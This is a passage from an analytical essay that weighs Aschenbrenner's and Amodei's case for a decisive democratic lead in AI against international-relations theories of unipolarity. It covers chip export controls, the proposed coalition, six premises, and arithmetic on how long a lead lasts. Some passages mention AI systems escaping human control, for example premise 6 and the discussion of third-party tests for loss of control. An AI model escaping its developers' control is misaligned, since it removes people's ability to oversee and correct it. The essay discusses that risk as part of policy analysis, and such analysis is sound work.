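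Aschenbrenner would promise the losers that the United States will stay out of their affairs, but Amodei makes no such promise. He hopes that the democracies will use their AI to win an information war and open channels that autocracies cannot block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with superhuman versions of the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He writes that the coalition would probably need only to counter attacks and let information flow freely, not to spread propaganda.

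The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to care much about that distinction. It would give up its chance of matching the democracies' power while its citizens received a tool designed to help them organize against it. A government might accept military inferiority if it could stay in office, but under Amodei's bargain it might lose office as well. His best answer is that the change would come gradually, through better education, higher living standards and free information, and that a regime in a hopeless position might prefer a slow risk to an immediate one.

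### Atoms for Peace and an "eternal 1991"

Amodei calls the offer of benefits "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower started in the 1950s to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology. He is right to be cautious about the comparison, because Eisenhower asked recipients to use the technology peacefully but did not ask them to support democracy. The Shah's Iran, for example, took part.

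The programme also showed how hard it is to share a technology only for peaceful uses. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The peaceful uses of AI may be even harder to separate, because a model that is good at designing medicines is probably also good at designing harmful compounds. The coalition could keep its models on its own computers and sell access to them, which would let it refuse dangerous requests. But it could also cut off any country that displeased it, so a cautious government might hesitate to let its hospitals and industry depend on those models.

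Amodei writes that, if all goes well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand and Francis Fukuyama's hope of a final triumph for liberal democracy comes true. In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed and Wohlforth's unipolar world began. Amodei combines the great concentration of power and the spread of democracy that happened around then, while Wohlforth's argument depends only on the concentration of power. In his theory, China can remain a one-party state indefinitely, as long as it sees no chance of displacing the United States.

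Amodei wants both but admits this would be very difficult. It would take close cooperation between governments and AI companies, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between threats and rewards. The unipolar order of 1991 also did not last, and even Brooks and Wohlforth think total unipolarity has ended. Amodei says only that the democracies "may be able to parlay" their superiority into a durable advantage.

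### Where the name comes from

In a footnote, Amodei credits the term "entente strategy" to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, an American research institute with a long history of defence work. He says the paper lays out roughly the strategy he describes, but he names no authors, and RAND does not appear to have published it under that title. The physicist Max Tegmark credits the term to both Amodei and RAND in *The Hopium Wars*, a rebuttal of the strategy. His main point is that nobody would control the machines produced by an AI race. He reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

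*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published two months after Amodei's essay, had a similar aim. It called on the United States to start working very hard with its allies "to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, was one of its four authors. Amodei thanked both Matheny and Cuéllar for their comments on an essay he published in 2026, so he has at least discussed these questions with them. This does not show that RAND as an institution favours the entente, and some of its researchers recommend something else. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whichever way the technology develops, and they explicitly decline to offer a plan for winning the race or slowing it.

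### One AI power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In some respects it came close to the best American models at a lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. About a week after R1's release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that American limits on chip sales still mattered, even though DeepSeek's success might seem to make them pointless. He also described his strategy in terms of unipolar and bipolar worlds.

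Amodei first observes that spending more on training produces better models fairly predictably. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40 per cent, and one that costs $100 million solves 60 per cent. New ideas keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and he guesses that it falls by a factor of about four each year. Amodei says companies respond by buying more chips, because a smarter model is worth so much that they put all the savings into training one. On this view, DeepSeek's efficiency makes every chip that China obtains more valuable.

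Amodei also thinks that people exaggerated DeepSeek's achievement. He judged V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, to be close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold in a year, and V3 performed only about as well as those models would have with half the spending, then V3 could have cost an eighth as much as they did without beating the trend. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many.

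Amodei expected that building powerful AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China got them as well, the world would be bipolar, with two countries making very rapid advances in science and technology. If China did not, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. He thought a temporary lead might then last, since AI systems could help build better ones.

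Political scientists would count the poles differently. Waltz's test requires a state to excel in every component of power, whereas Amodei looks at one technology because he expects the rest to follow from it. He also treats the United States and its allies as a single pole. Brooks and Wohlforth would not treat even the European Union that way, although its governments are far more closely tied together. This matters because the coalition can deny chips to China only if every member that makes chips or chipmaking machines agrees to give up the sales. Wohlforth thought alliances were bad at sharing such costs, but he had in mind weaker states combining against a leader. This coalition would form around the leader, which could reward or pressure the others.

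Waltz argued that a world of two superpowers was the stable one. Amodei doubts that two AI powers would stay equal, so he does not consider whether they might deter each other in the same way. Even if their models were equally good, he thinks, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. It also has what he calls "military-strategic advantages", which he does not spell out, and a large industrial base, which matters because drones designed with AI's help still have to be built in large numbers. In his view, these strengths combined with equal AI could give China a commanding lead in everything.

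The argument about factories is plausible, but it also weakens Amodei's unipolar scenario. If industry decides the contest when the models are equal, it must still matter when one side's models are better. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks, in response to Amodei's later work, why model capabilities should be decisive while manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics "fade into the background". Amodei could reply that much better AI would soon design much better factories, but the leader would still have to build them, and the value of a short lead depends partly on how long that takes.

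Amodei never says outright that his unipolar world would be peaceful. He comes closest when he writes that the Chinese government has behaved aggressively abroad and would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI. Like Wohlforth, he thinks the leader's advantage restrains the others. The next month, Jordan Schneider interviewed him for the newsletter ChinaTalk and asked how someone who feared an AI race had come to support export controls. Amodei replied that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he still worried about a race between two equally matched countries. Aschenbrenner fears a close race for much the same reason.

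### Why chips would decide the outcome

Amodei calls well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that can prevent China from getting millions of chips, and therefore the most important factor in whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar. He singles out chips largely by eliminating other factors. DeepSeek's engineers are very talented, so a shortage of skill will not hold China back. The company's total spending is not vastly different from that of American laboratories, and its efficiency gains were the kind that every leading company regularly finds.

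China could try to make the chips itself. Amodei had addressed this possibility three weeks earlier in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They said that Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and that China might not be able to produce enough of them. They took the lack of any noteworthy Ascend cluster outside China as a sign that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home.

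Chips could also be smuggled, but Amodei argues that smuggling gets harder as the quantity grows. Traders can hide $1 billion of business, but hiding $10 billion is hard and hiding $100 billion is harder. A million chips are also difficult to move physically. He saw the reported mix of DeepSeek's chips as evidence that the controls worked. Some were H100s, which the rules had banned from the start, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Others were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, or H20s, which were still legal when he wrote and which he wanted to ban. DeepSeek had therefore obtained many of its chips through gaps that officials could close. He argued that if the controls had failed completely, the company would have had only H100s.

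Amodei's argument about smuggling is strong, but calling export controls "the only thing" goes too far. As Aschenbrenner pointed out, a rich government could pay more for Huawei's chips. Amodei's stronger point is that money does not help if the factories cannot make enough chips. But China's factories could improve, and then the controls would only delay a bipolar world. The controls also work only while Washington keeps them, and Trump relaxed them within the year.

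Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei, its chief executive, has a commercial as well as a strategic interest in these controls. He says they are not a way to "duck the competition", because American companies will need better models in any case. In response to Amodei, a writer for the technology site 404 Media said they would take an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but did not accept that these were the only two choices.

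### Corr's conditions for Beijing

Anders Corr, who holds a doctorate in government from Harvard and publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, soon became an enthusiastic supporter of Amodei's essay. Corr (2025) wrote in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* that people had long discussed using military AI to deter autocracies. As far as he knew, though, nobody before Amodei had proposed offering those governments the benefits of AI in exchange for peace, and then using AI to defeat their censorship.

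Amodei asks adversaries only in general terms to give up competing with democracies, while Corr would give Beijing AI-enhanced goods and services only if it ended its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Under his plan, AI would then get around the censors, Chinese citizens would learn more about democracy, and in time they would build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr thinks the benefits might be so great that Beijing would even agree to lift censorship itself. He wants the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force and carry out the strategy within months, with Taiwan and South Korea closely involved because they make so many of the chips.

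Corr's conditions improve the plan because they are much easier to check than Amodei's "give up competing with democracies". Other governments can see whether Chinese ships and aircraft are harassing their neighbours. But Beijing would have to make a large concession. It regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, and Corr asks it to abandon force there in return for benefits that he openly hopes will help Chinese citizens change the system.

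Corr is also more confident than Amodei. Amodei says a coalition "may" turn its superiority into a "durable" advantage, while Corr describes a permanent one. He says the plan is possible if the democracies hold a monopoly on the most powerful AI. He also considers the possibility of an AI that knows a million times more than all of today's science. Beijing has less reason to accept the plan as the monopoly weakens and the benefits shrink. If China could build models nearly as good, it could have most of the medicines and economic growth without making any concessions.

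### The coalition in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The earlier essay had described a civilization that came safely through the arrival of powerful AI. The new one dealt with the dangers on the way, including attacks with biological weapons, AI systems that escape control, and a highly repressive tyranny run with AI. He compared this period to a turbulent rite of passage. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, complained that even the industry's most thoughtful leader divided the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It added that he was supplying the American military while its commander-in-chief was attacking other countries.

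In May, Anthropic took up the argument as a company when it published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It said that democracies had to lead in both developing and deploying AI. It called computing power the most important ingredient and said that democracies already had a substantial lead in it, so their task was mostly to avoid squandering that lead or helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

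Amodei described the coalition in most detail in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, under controls that he wanted governments to expand and tighten. They would also defend one another, and together build enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power to do so. He rejected the idea that the main goal should be to spread American technology around the world, a goal close to that of Trump's AI Action Plan. In his view, AI "resets the whole game board", and governments should not treat it as a matter of trade.

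To show what was at stake, Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and 10 million to weapons research. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing the Marines of the Second World War, who came more than four centuries later. By Aschenbrenner's figures, three years of AI-driven weapons research would equal a little over thirty ordinary years, which Aschenbrenner considered a decisive lead. Amodei does not explain why his gap is more than ten times as large, so his comparison is best read as meaning that the weaker side would have no chance.

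The terms of membership had also changed since 2024. The coalition would recruit democracies first, but countries "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists who tried to misuse AI.

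China could in principle join the coalition, which Amodei would eventually like to include the whole world, but it would first have to dismantle much of its surveillance system. He proposes no separate arrangement with a China that stays outside, even on accidents or terrorism, and writes that the coalition would put democracies in the best position "to contain and outcompete" such regimes. The Decoder, a technology news site, called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The comparison is slightly inexact, because the two Cold War superpowers also negotiated arms limits and ran a hotline while trying to contain each other.

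### Slowing down without falling behind

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He still opposed stopping altogether because he thought it would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

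Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarizes the proposal in three stages. AI companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, a step Anthropic committed to. Laboratories in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate. Eventually there would be "some degree of international coordination", including with China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

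Amodei still wanted to keep a lead over China. Bauschard, who reviewed the essay the day after it appeared, found him arguing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), Amodei also acknowledged the tension between slowing down and staying ahead, and proposed further limits on transferring advanced chips to China.

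Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead and halve their pace while Chinese laboratories keep theirs. The Chinese would gain half a year every year and catch up in two. If chip controls halved the Chinese pace as well, the gap would stay the same. In 2024 Amodei wanted a lead so that democracies could gain military superiority and set terms for everyone else. By September 2026 a lead also served the purpose Aschenbrenner had given it, which was to allow time for safety work. Chip controls would let American laboratories take that time without losing their lead.

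As an easier alternative, the columnist in Observer suggests continuing development at full speed and delaying only the release of new models. This would not reduce American capability. But Amodei asked for slower improvement in the models themselves, and a laboratory could lose control of a dangerous system before releasing it. Alberto thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and China is too far behind to take advantage.

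The proposal looked much less generous in China. The state-run *Global Times*, in a passage Alberto quotes, described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from the governance of AI. Amodei's fear of losing control of AI is consistent with his other writing about the risks, so there is little reason to think it a pretext. But a country in second place would have grounds for suspicion even if it shared that fear. The chip limits would hold it back from the start, and it would be invited to coordinate only after the companies ahead of it had settled the pace among themselves.

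Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then he was focusing on domestic measures, and he set out principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily to meet them. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that this matters enormously in a world where many actors can build it. In the unipolar world he had described in early 2025, only the United States and its allies would have made those choices.

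## The premises of the two arguments compared

Neither Aschenbrenner's chapter nor the section on peace and government in *Machines of Loving Grace* cites Wohlforth. Amodei comes closest to the debates of the 1990s when he mentions Francis Fukuyama, whose "end of history" Monteiro also finds echoed in Wohlforth's theory. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei sets out his case in numbered steps, so the premises below are a reconstruction. A reader has to accept them to conclude that a decisive lead in AI would stabilize the world.

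### The six premises

1. The United States or a coalition of democracies can win a decisive lead in AI without provoking a major war.
2. The lead turns into superiority in every element of power that matters.
3. The superiority lasts.
4. Rivals respond by accepting the leader's terms.
5. The leader uses its power with restraint.
6. The leader controls its own AI systems.

If all six premises are true, the lead stabilizes the world. Premises 1 to 3 establish that the leader gets ahead and stays ahead. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to show that its position is peaceful, because an unbeatable state might still face desperate rivals or start wars itself. Premise 6 is needed because a government that loses control of its AI no longer has a lead, however good its laboratories are.

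Six premises are a lot to rely on at once. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 per cent. But the premises are not independent, because a lead large enough to make rivals accept terms (premise 4) also gives them a stronger reason to stop anyone from winning it (premise 1). If a premise were false, peace would still be possible, but it would have a cause other than the lead.

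| Premise of the AI argument | Wohlforth's counterpart | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Democracies can win the lead without provoking a major war | None. The Soviet collapse had already left one superpower | New |
| 2. A lead in AI turns into superiority in every element of power that matters | The United States already leads in every element, though other states keep their nuclear deterrents | Strengthened |
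| 3. The superiority lasts | The lead lasts for decades, because of its size, American geography and the weakness of coalitions | Shared, for different reasons |
| 4. Rivals accept the leader's terms | Rivals do not challenge the leader, and weaker states have reason to side with it | Strengthened |
| 5. The leader uses its power with restraint | The leader defends the existing order and stays involved in it | Strengthened |
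| 6. The leader controls its own AI | None. Fleets and factories do not pursue aims of their own | New |

Wohlforth also relies on the leader's daily work of calming quarrels between other states, which the AI writers mostly leave out. Wohlforth (2012) conceded to Monteiro that the distribution of power alone does not fully explain why the major powers fight each other so little. The leader must also choose to provide security in the most important regions. Amodei's coalition would defend its own members, which covers part of this role. Aschenbrenner has the leader enforce rules about superintelligence but does not explain who would keep the peace between, say, India and Pakistan.

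The conclusions also differ. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that unipolarity "favors the absence of war among the great powers" compared with other systems, which he calls a relative claim. Aschenbrenner needs the lead to prevent more than great-power war, because he fears that terrorists and small states will get hold of some of the new weapons. A leader could fail to prevent that even if it deterred every great power.

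### Holding a lead and bidding for one

Wohlforth, quoted by Monteiro, summed up the end of the Cold War as "2 – 1 = 1". The Soviet Union collapsed, so the United States did not have to overtake anyone. It already had its lead by the time other governments had to decide how to respond.

A government responding to an AI lead would face a different choice, because the lead would still be growing. Suppose it thinks that sabotage or war has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the leader this year, a 20 per cent chance next year and none after that. If it is ever going to act, it should act now. A government facing a lead that is already ten years old might put its chances at 2 per cent both this year and next, so it loses nothing by waiting. Wohlforth explains why the second government would wait, but his reasoning does not show that the first would too, even if both leads end up the same size.

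Ikenberry and colleagues also argue that polarity involves a threshold, and that the more clearly a real system passes it, the more confident analysts can be that the theory will describe what happens. A state still trying to win a decisive lead has not passed the threshold. Wohlforth himself later called unipolarity "totally inadequate" for assessing how the American position had changed since 1991. The concept is even less suited to predicting how other states will behave while one state's position is changing from month to month.

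Aschenbrenner could object that his policy is as defensive as Wohlforth's, since the United States is already ahead. "The US has a lead," he writes. "We just have to keep it." But America's lead in 2024 was in research and chips, and Aschenbrenner himself thought China could erase it by theft and construction. He wants a lead that would allow the United States to dictate terms, which nobody has ever had in AI. Keeping the smaller lead is a way of winning the larger one, and a rival would worry about the larger one.

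Aschenbrenner openly acknowledges the danger of the transition. Besides conceding the incentives for a first strike, he notes that people's predicted dates for AGI and for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan are close together, both around 2027. As an analogy for Taiwan, he asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. He thinks there is a real chance that the final stage of the race will take place during a world war. He therefore doubts Premise 1, although his argument needs it. In the section on peace in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes almost nothing about this danger. He describes how isolated adversaries would come to accept the coalition's bargain, but not what they might try while the coalition was still gaining its advantage.

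### Many kinds of power or one technology

In Wohlforth's account, the American lead is the sum of many separate advantages. If one of these weakens, the others remain.

The AI writers start with a lead in AI and expect the other advantages to follow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei predicts that AI will be "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". Premise 2 therefore depends on a process that Wohlforth's argument did not need. Better AI has to lead to better research, the research has to lead to new weapons and machines, and someone has to build these in large numbers before the rival catches up.

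Wohlforth wrote in *Russia in Global Affairs* that such conversions have become harder. He expects China to need decades to catch up, partly because modern weapons are complex.

One therefore cannot simply add Wohlforth's reasons for a lasting lead to Aschenbrenner's reasons for a decisive one. If weapons remain slow and difficult to develop, the existing American lead is safe, but an AI lead of a year or two will not produce a new military in time to matter. If AI makes weapons quick to develop, an AI lead of that length may be decisive, but the difficulty that was holding China back is gone. Premise 3 then depends on China not getting the AI. The theft of a single file of model weights could damage this kind of lead more than the loss of several aircraft carriers would damage the kind Wohlforth describes.

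### Keeping an order or changing it

Monteiro classifies a leading state's strategy by how it treats the international status quo, which he divides into territorial arrangements, political alignments and the distribution of power. He calls the strategy defensive dominance if the state tries to preserve all three, offensive dominance if it tries to change any of them in its own favour, and disengagement if it stops caring about them. He points out that Wohlforth assumes defensive dominance throughout.

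By Monteiro's definition, Aschenbrenner's strategy is offensive because it aims to change the distribution of power. It is otherwise quite conservative. The winner would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs, so China would keep its government and presumably its borders. Amodei also wants to change alignments, by drawing more and more countries into the coalition.

Some versions also seek to change how rival states are governed at home, which Monteiro's scheme does not cover. Corr openly presents the entente as a way to democratize China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises, without fully adopting, the view that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Under these versions, a rival government would have to risk its own survival, so they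 depend more on premise 4 than Aschenbrenner's does.

Nuclear weapons sharpen the contrast. Wohlforth's unipolar world contains several states that the leader cannot safely attack. In 2011 Monteiro counted eight, all with nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably allow its owner to destroy these states' nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He does not recommend such an attack, but all eight states, including two American allies, would face that possibility.

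A state with that ability would be a "hegemon" in Monteiro's sense, a state that can control the external behaviour of all the others. He says that his theory of unipolarity stops applying at that point. Wohlforth's argument would not fit such a world very well either, because he explains why states that are still free to compete decide not to, and a hegemon could take that decision away from them.

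### Where Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both doubt that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI, but Aschenbrenner is more confident. He thinks a decisive advantage over nuclear forces is likely and presents it as a measure of what the winner could do. Amodei says only that he is not "totally sure" deterrence would hold, in reply to people who think democracies could rely on their nuclear weapons if an autocracy had the better AI. This weaker claim is enough for his purpose, since a government might reasonably prepare for a threat it considers only possible.

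They started further apart on premise 3, how long a lead would last. Aschenbrenner expected the leader to pull away irreversibly. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepted that AI would probably help to build better AI, but expected the effect to be "smaller than you might imagine" because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. This fits his description of a temporary advantage that democracies would have to make durable. By January 2026 he was more worried and had moved much closer to Aschenbrenner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he warned of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to design the next and the leader becomes difficult to catch.

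Amodei says more than Aschenbrenner about how to restrain the countries that lead in AI. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he hopes the American constitutional tradition will be strong enough to prevent it. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears most, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on the body. He argues that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and make sure that no small group could command an army of drones alone.

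Most of these limits protect the leader's own citizens. Amodei is much less specific about what the leader could do to a foreign government, which is what that government would want to know. He suggests an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, but he also wants the coalition to be able to contain autocracies and limit what they do at home. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference is simpler and, if believed, would probably appeal more to Beijing.

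On premise 6, both accept that developers may lose control of very capable systems. Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the time that a long lead would provide. Amodei also wants the law to require qualified third parties to test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to let the government block the release of a model that failed. Such tests could begin whether or not a country was ahead, while the pause Aschenbrenner has in mind is practical only with a comfortable lead.

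### "Better us than them" and "a lead brings peace"

Writers on AI strategy often treat two claims as one, though each needs its own argument. The first is that a democratic lead would be better than an authoritarian one, which compares two possible leaders. The second is that any large lead keeps the peace, which compares a world that has a leader with a world that has none.

An example with invented numbers shows how a democratic lead in AI could be better than an authoritarian one and still not bring peace. Suppose the chance of a great-power war over the next twenty years is 30 per cent if an autocracy leads, 20 per cent if the democracies lead, and 10 per cent if the two sides stay roughly level. A democratic lead is then clearly better than an authoritarian one, because war is less likely and people are freer. But it still doubles the risk of war compared with rough parity, and an authoritarian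 lead triples it.

Wohlforth argues that a lead brings peace. Monteiro points out that the peace in Wohlforth's theory comes from the distribution of power, not from any particular quality of the leading state. If Wohlforth is right, an equally large Chinese lead should also end rivalry over who leads the world, provided that China stayed involved and was content with the order it had. Few supporters of an American lead in AI would find that reassuring. Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but he thinks the record of such dictatorships makes it unwise to count on this.

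Aschenbrenner and Amodei are closer to John Ikenberry, who explains the peace after 1991 differently. In Monteiro's summary, Ikenberry credits the institutions through which the United States leads and other countries' wide acceptance of them. On this account, the leader's character is essential and the size of its lead matters less, because, as Monteiro notes, those institutions had been working since the start of the Cold War, when the United States had a powerful rival.

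Someone who accepted the invented numbers could still prefer a democratic lead to a balance for reasons other than peace. Amodei imagines a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have equally good AI and none can overpower the others, but each can repress its own people with little fear of revolt. He wants to prevent this even if no country conquers another. This is a serious argument for a democratic lead, but it concerns freedom, so showing that the lead made war more likely would not refute it.

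Altman's claim that there is "no third option" obscures the difference between the two arguments. If one side is certain to win, the risk of war in a balanced world does not affect the choice, and "better us than them" is reason enough for a government to seek the lead. But this shows only that an American or allied lead would be less dangerous than an authoritarian one, which is a weaker claim than that it would stabilize the world. The argument also requires evidence that the two sides could not stay roughly level, and descriptions of how badly an authoritarian winner would behave do not provide it.

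## Whether an AI lead would put the leader beyond challenge

In Wohlforth's theory, other states leave the leader alone because they see no way to beat it. A lead in AI would have the same effect only if it turned into superiority in everything else that decides wars and bargains (premise 2) and if it lasted (premise 3).

### From better AI to other kinds of power

Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect superintelligence to yield every other kind of power because it could do the research behind all of them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, however, argues from the history of technology that inventions such as electricity and the computer shift the balance of power only after they have spread through a whole economy. The country that spreads them most widely, he argues, gains more than the one that invents them first. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic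 Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from West Point on AI and nuclear weapons, applies his argument to superintelligence. Even a very powerful AI might change little at first, because such technologies have taken years or decades to spread.

Factory owners who bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in output came around the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit.

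Ding finds the same pattern in contests between great powers. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standard parts through many American industries, and to the many ordinary engineers who could work with them. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. He argues that it didn't because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

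If Ding is right, a short lead in invention is easy to lose. Suppose one country builds a new kind of AI four months before its rival but needs five years to spread it through its factories and armed forces, while the rival needs only four years. The rival would finish spreading it eight months earlier.

Aschenbrenner could answer that AI could do much of the work of spreading AI, whereas people had to rewire factories for electricity. If AI can replace engineers and managers as well as scientists, a country might spread it through the economy in two years, where countries adopting earlier technologies needed thirty. Ding's cases cannot rule this out, because none of the technologies in them could do such work.

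In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon explains why some delay would remain. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to work out the production process and build the factories, and the armed forces would then have to learn to fight with the drones. Each step takes thousands of small decisions by people who have different goals and withhold some of what they know. A more capable AI would not settle their disputes over which state gets the factory or which part of the army loses its budget.

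For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption of AI as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

The delay would vary by field. A government could use a better model almost at once to look for flaws in a rival's software or to sort satellite pictures it already has, but it could not build a new fleet as quickly. For the first year or two, an AI lead would probably bring a large advantage in cyber operations and intelligence but a small one in most things that people have to build, which falls short of superiority in every element of power.

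Superior technology has also failed to win wars, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on risks from AI. The United States was far ahead of the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban, and it lost to both. These defeats count against the idea that a leader could dictate terms to anyone. They are weaker evidence against Wohlforth's theory, which is about rivals for world leadership. An advocate of the AI lead might add that robot soldiers would spare the casualties that turned American voters against these wars. But Washington also failed to set up governments in Saigon and Kabul that could survive without it, and robots would not obviously have helped with that.

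### The arithmetic of a lead

How long a lead lasts depends on how AI capability grows. Suppose that, on some measure, capability doubles every four months for both the leader and the follower. A follower four months behind has half the leader's capability, and a follower two years behind has one sixty-fourth, because two years contain six doublings. These ratios stay the same even as both countries improve enormously.

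The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's does change if better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. A simple formula for this is A(t) = 1/(1 − t), where A is the leader's capability and t is time. The growth rate is proportional to capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower who is behind by a time τ has capability 1/(1 − t + τ). The ratio is therefore 1 + τ/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

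If one unit of time is 40 months and the follower is four months behind, τ is 0.1.

| Time before the leader's curve becomes infinite | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 20 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 days | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 |

The follower is four months behind in every row. This lag hardly matters for the first three years but becomes the most important factor in the last two weeks. That pattern underlies Aschenbrenner's belief that a few months could be decisive.

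But capability cannot actually become infinite. At some point a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments will slow the leader down. Suppose this happens at a capability of 100, and that the follower can reach the same ceiling. The leader gets there with an elevenfold advantage, but the follower catches up four months later. Premise 3 then holds only if the leader uses those four months to gain something that the follower cannot undo.

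Growth could also slow down. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, capability might rise with the square of time instead of doubling at regular intervals. Twelve months after starting, the leader would then be 2.25 times as capable as a follower four months behind. After 100 months, it would be about 1.09 times as capable, a difference few people would notice.

The answer therefore depends on whether AI speeds up AI research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. In 2024 Amodei expected only a modest effect, but in 2026 he warned of a runaway advantage. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues, who could draw on OpenAI's own experience, still listed when and how AI would speed up militarily important science among the main open questions.

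All three calculations also leave out how the two countries affect each other's progress. A follower falls less far behind if it copies the leader's work, and further behind if it cannot buy chips. Scoring twice as high on some measure of AI also does not make a country twice as strong.

### How far behind the followers are

Nobody directly measures the AI gap between the United States and China. The nearest substitute is the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The best closed models are American and most of the best open ones are Chinese.

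In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points on an index that combines many tests. On 20 April the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and three days after Kimi's release OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4. Epoch's error ranges for Kimi and the new OpenAI model overlap.

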